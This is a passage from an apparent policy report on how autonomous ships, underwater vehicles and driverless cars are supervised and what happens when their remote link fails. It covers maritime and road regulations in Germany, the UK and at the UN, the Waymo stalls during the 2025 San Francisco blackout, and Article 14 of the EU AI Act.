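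If a ship loses its link six minutes before a bend in a channel, it can safely hold a fixed course for a short time. If the link is not restored, the ship would run aground at the bend, and it could hit a crossing ferry before then.

The ship could also continue, using its own software to follow the channel and avoid traffic. This disturbs other ships least, as long as the software works. If the software misjudges another vessel's movements, nobody in the control centre can correct it. Other crews may also call the ship by radio and get no answer, because their calls reach the operator over the link that failed.

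| Response | Main danger | Who bears more of the risk | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Collision from behind; drifting aground | Following ships | Open water, or an immediate danger ahead |
| Anchor | Blocked channel; damaged cables | All traffic; cable owners | A suitable place outside the channel |
| Hold course | Grounding at a bend; collision | Ships ahead and crossing | Interruptions of seconds |
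| Continue alone | An uncorrected software error | Everyone nearby | Tested software and working sensors |

If the ship's sensors and steering still work, it should slow down, continue through the bend under its own software and anchor in a waiting area agreed in advance. If they have failed as well, stopping or anchoring at once may be the least bad choice. The designers therefore need more than one fallback for the same channel, and the software has to detect which equipment still works.

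During the outage, the master can still telephone the harbour's traffic service, whose staff could then warn other ships by radio and follow the silent ship on radar. For this to work, the traffic service must know beforehand what the ship will do.

The ship could also signal that it is "not under command", with two red lights at night. Most other vessels must then keep out of its way. But the regulations reserve this signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required because of an exceptional circumstance, so a ship whose software can still avoid traffic does not qualify. If an owner programmed a ship to stop and show the lights at every outage, other crews would have to deal with a fault that the owner had foreseen.

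### Ships in service and on trial

Ships described as autonomous often depend heavily on people. Operators in Plymouth monitored and controlled the uncrewed survey vessel PIONEER by satellite. Its June 2026 voyage was a successful test of remote operation, but it gives little evidence of how the vessel would perform in busy water without its operators.

Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian electric container ship, entered service in 2022 on a short coastal route with a crew aboard. Albrecht and colleagues (2025) cite it as a prominent example of a vessel built with autonomy as the goal, and note that existing products and demonstrators still rely on a human operator as a safeguard. A crew on board is the strongest safeguard against a lost link because they can take control of the ship without it.

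Japan's MEGURI 2040 project has tested four vessels with two remote operations centres. Sharing a centre saves staff, but one failure there could cut off several ships at once. The MASS Code therefore requires that a centre's failure not leave any of its ships in an unsafe state.

A crewless ship may also meet people who need rescue. The master still has a duty to help, and the code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for rescued people to talk to the control centre. Read literally, the requirement that the master be on board whenever other people are would also apply after a rescue. The drafters probably did not intend this, but the mandatory version should make that clear.

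### Whether a civil AUV is a ship

The MASS Code covers surface cargo ships, so it does not apply to a research AUV. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, expressly includes submersibles in its definition of a ship. The collision regulations cover any craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A lawyer could argue that this includes an AUV because it transports its instruments, or excludes it because instruments are not cargo and the vehicle travels under the water rather than on it.

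Tärnholm and Liwång report a similar dispute over whether an autonomous system is a vessel, a sensor or a weapon. They conclude that, whatever its status, it should at least be able to avoid endangering other vessels. This is a sound minimum, because an AUV in a ship's path poses the same danger to the crew however it is classified.

If every AUV were classified as a ship, Article 94 would require each to have its own master and officers, even a two-metre glider that one person can launch from a small boat. Treating such a vehicle as equipment of the ship that launches it is more practical, because that ship's master is already responsible for safe operations. This does not work for a long-range vehicle that leaves from a harbour and travels alone. AMSA supports flag states taking responsibility for vessels under their flag, but an unregistered AUV may have no flag state.

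Submerged craft have no international traffic code like the collision regulations for surface vessels. A vehicle deep under water has little traffic to avoid, but it may meet fishing nets, cables, submarines and other AUVs. It often poses the greatest risk to other people when it surfaces. The collision regulations apply there, but the vehicle floats too low for a ship's crew to see easily and may be unable to move out of the way quickly.

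### What operators, coastal states and insurers require

UNCLOS also restricts where an AUV may go. In another country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, underwater vehicles exercising the right of innocent passage must "navigate on the surface and … show their flag". Using a vehicle for research there requires the coastal state's consent, as it normally does out to 200 nautical miles.

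UNCLOS requires researchers to apply to the coastal state at least six months ahead and describe their methods, their equipment, the exact area and the dates. A supervisor would set much the same limits on an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) before losing contact, but here the coastal state can object to them. UNCLOS also requires research equipment to carry identification and adequate warning signals, so the owner of an AUV classified as equipment still has safety duties.

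Most other requirements come from the operator's own organisation. Autosub3's owner, for example, set an acceptable probability of loss before sending it under the ice, although no treaty required this.

Insurance can impose similar discipline. For a vehicle worth €3 million with a 10 per cent chance of loss, the expected loss is €300,000, so the insurer has a strong reason to ask for better tests or a shorter mission. The risk of harm to other people is harder to price because there have been few accidents to base an estimate on. An international convention on wreck removal makes insurance compulsory for ships, including submersibles, of 300 gross tonnage or more, but research AUVs are all far smaller than that. National law or a client's contract may require cover for smaller vehicles.

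### Less oversight for less risk

When the underwater vehicle Ran disappeared under the ice in 2024, the University of Gothenburg lost the vehicle and the data on board, but nobody was hurt. A passenger ferry out of control can kill hundreds of people, which is a good reason to supervise it much more closely.

A three-tonne AUV moving at 1.7 metres per second has about 4,300 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a family car at 9 km/h. A 2,000-tonne ferry at 15 knots has almost 14,000 times as much. The ferry also carries people who did not choose the software and who would need help to leave in an emergency. The MASS Code does not cover passenger ships.

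A failure rate that is acceptable for an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) would be far too high for a passenger ferry. The director responsible for the AUV Autosub3 accepted a 10 per cent risk of losing it over a small set of missions. Suppose a ferry makes 5,000 crossings a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. Its chance of a fatal accident in a year is about 0.5 per cent, which many passengers would think too high. A ferry therefore needs someone who can intervene throughout the crossing, which in practice means a crew on board. An AUV in remote water can reasonably spend a day without a supervisor.

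Even a small AUV can do harm, for example by surfacing under a dinghy or damaging a reef. Larger vehicles can catch fishing nets. In 1990 a crewed British submarine, HMS Trenchant, snagged the nets of the fishing boat Antares off Scotland and dragged the boat under, killing all four people on board. A three-tonne AUV is much less likely to sink a trawler than a submarine of several thousand tonnes, but civil vehicles are becoming larger and travelling further. An operator sending a large one through a fishing ground without communications should have to show that it can avoid nets, or else keep it in contact with someone who knows where the boats are.

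## Road vehicles and their remote operators

A driverless car usually has a much better link than an underwater vehicle, but far less time to use it. A mobile-phone network can deliver a short message in a few hundredths of a second. Cameras, video compression and screens add further delays, so a remote driver's picture may easily be two or three tenths of a second old. In 0.3 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 m, while Autosub3 would move half a metre.

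Suppose a child runs into the road 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver in the car who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², stops after 27.7 m. A remote driver with the same reaction time and a total delay of 0.2 seconds needs 30.4 m to stop and hits the child at about 9 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car hits the child at about 29 km/h.

### Steering a car or answering its questions

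In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle directly from what the German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *Remote Driving* calls an external control centre. In remote assistance, the vehicle does all the driving and a person responds to its requests for help. Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) describes an assistant who helps a vehicle continue when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant might plot a way around an obstacle or confirm a route that the software suggests.

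Remote driving needs continuous video with a short, steady delay. Most of the data travels from the car to the control room, the direction in which mobile networks usually have less capacity. At the video quality assumed earlier for a ship's look-out, a view of 210 degrees would need about 53 megabits per second. Many mobile connections cannot upload that much, so the car has to compress the picture. The car has no driver whenever the link drops out, even for a second.

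A remote assistant can work with a few images and a slower link. The car has often stopped before it sends a request, and its software continues to detect pedestrians. If the assistant takes ten seconds to answer, half a second of link delay lengthens the wait by only 5 per cent. An AUV that queries its supervisor about uncertain sonar images works in much the same way.

A practical way to tell a remote driver from a remote assistant is to ask whether the person or the car has to brake when a child runs into the road. A remote driver has to brake, and can be at fault like any other driver. An assistant who has confirmed a route is relying on the car to brake, so the company that built or runs the system is more naturally to blame for a collision, unless the assistant confirmed the route carelessly.

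The official terms are less settled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises proposed United Nations guidance in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. According to the summary, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean helping with tactical decisions while the system performs the entire driving task, and the working group had failed to agree on definitions. DGITM (2024), a department of the French transport ministry, quotes the European Union's firmer approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which a "remote intervention operator" may not drive the vehicle.

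### Germany's two sets of rules

Germany has a separate law for each arrangement. Its Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021, and an ordinance with the detailed rules followed a year later, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). The act allows cars to drive themselves in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres, but does not have to watch the car constantly.

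Under the German act, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor, with the data needed to judge it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The act sets no maximum delay for these exchanges, but if the radio link fails, the car must stop safely. German law therefore does not permit a car to make the long journeys out of contact that an AUV makes.

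The rules for remote driving are far more detailed and appear in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The remote operator is legally the driver while they control the vehicle or ought to be controlling it. They must be in Germany, pass an alcohol test before each shift and drive only one vehicle at a time. Equipment in the control station monitors their attention. If they leave their seat or ignore its warnings, the vehicle must stop itself.

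The ordinance also sets a number for delay, which the MASS Code does not:

delay from camera to screen + delay from controls to vehicle ≤ 0.2 seconds

If the total is higher, the driver must slow down until the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

new speed = present speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay

At 80 km/h, the highest speed the ordinance allows, a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the limit to 64 km/h. If the delay persists after the vehicle has slowed, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, lowering the limit to 51 km/h and then 41 km/h. A small excess delay will therefore gradually slow the vehicle to a very low speed if it lasts.

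The driving experiments described earlier suggest that the limit of 0.2 seconds is plausible but leaves little margin, and that slowing down only partly compensates for delay. The ordinance helps somewhat by requiring the control station to display the current delay and the stopping distance, including the metres travelled during the delay.

When an essential data connection breaks, the vehicle must detect the failure, stop in as safe a place as possible without endangering other road users, and switch on its hazard lights. It therefore needs some autonomy, even though a person normally does all the driving. The ordinance allows this stopping function to be less capable than a full automated driving system, but also requires a separate emergency braking system. Remote driving can resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause of the failure, although a person in the vehicle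 may drive it away.

### British and United Nations rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under the act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A car with a human on the loop who is ready to take over is therefore not legally driving itself.

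Under the act, if a car has no one aboard who can take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The act gives no figure for delay and leaves the technical details of links and safe stops to regulations and to the approval of each vehicle. It does not create a permit system for remote driving. In June 2025 the government planned small passenger services for spring 2026 and full implementation of the act for the second half of 2027, so the operator's duties are not yet fully in place.

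The United Nations rules are also incomplete. In June 2026 a UN forum approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Countries write the first text into their own law, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Under the second, Regulation No. 185, countries recognise each other's approvals.

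Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

The regulation relies mainly on a manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring of vehicles in use, and less on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026, reporting from the drafting sessions). This approach suits very different vehicles but gives little guidance on remote operators. The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, "remote termination" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the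 subjects the first version does not address.

The UN rules specify when a vehicle must make a safe stop, but not how. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up stationary with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Delay | Monitoring | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
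| German autonomous-driving act | In force | No figure | Supervisor available, but not watching constantly | Vehicle stops safely by itself |
| German remote-driving ordinance | In force until 30 November 2030 | 0.2 s in total; lower speed above that | One driver per vehicle, with attention checks | Vehicle stops safely by itself |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but not fully implemented | No figure | Licensed operator detects and handles problems | Left to regulations and approvals |
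| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | No common figure | Manufacturer monitors vehicles in use | Connectivity left for a later version |

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, affecting some 130,000 residents according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled in the streets. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several taxis stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that the cars blocked junctions and main roads and, according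 to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how its cars added to gridlock during a power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The late answers added to the congestion. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. The city's emergency department had advised residents to stay at home.

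Suppose ten remote assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question about a car, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If five questions arrive each minute, a car rarely waits. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait seven and a half minutes for an assistant. Cutting the link's delay from half a second to a tenth of a second would make no noticeable difference. Ten more assistants would clear the queue, but on an ordinary day they would have almost nothing to do.

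Waymo's account does not establish that every data link worked. When Centro's *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025) appeared, the company had not answered a reporter's question about whether slow mobile data had also played a part. However, Waymo could direct its fleet to pull over and park, which suggests that it could still reach many of its cars. Even if slow data also delayed some answers, the shortage of attention would still have been a separate problem.

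Waymo paused its service that evening and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It then began giving them more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It explained that its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment, when it was especially cautious, and no longer suited the size of its fleet. Reducing confirmation requests is a sensible way to prevent a backlog, but it also removes a human check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the assistants had told a car not to go, and Waymo gives no figure for this.

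The stalled cars also show a weakness in judging the safety of a stop one vehicle at a time. Dozens of cars stopped at junctions without working traffic lights can hold up an ambulance, even if each car alone would only be a nuisance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called on regulators to demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network together, so the cars would need more help from remote operators but be unable to request it.

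### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state. This is close to having a human on the loop, though the oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 has no specific rule for a machine whose overseer has lost contact with it.

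Article 14 of the EU AI Act has little direct effect on vehicles and ships. The act leaves cars and marine equipment mostly to existing EU laws for those industries. The European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws, but a carmaker does not have to comply with the article itself. The article can apply directly to AI safety components used to manage road traffic, and to some AI safety components of recreational boats. The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an armed naval AUV.

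Even where Article 14 applies, its duties have not yet begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists separately, such as traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as boats.
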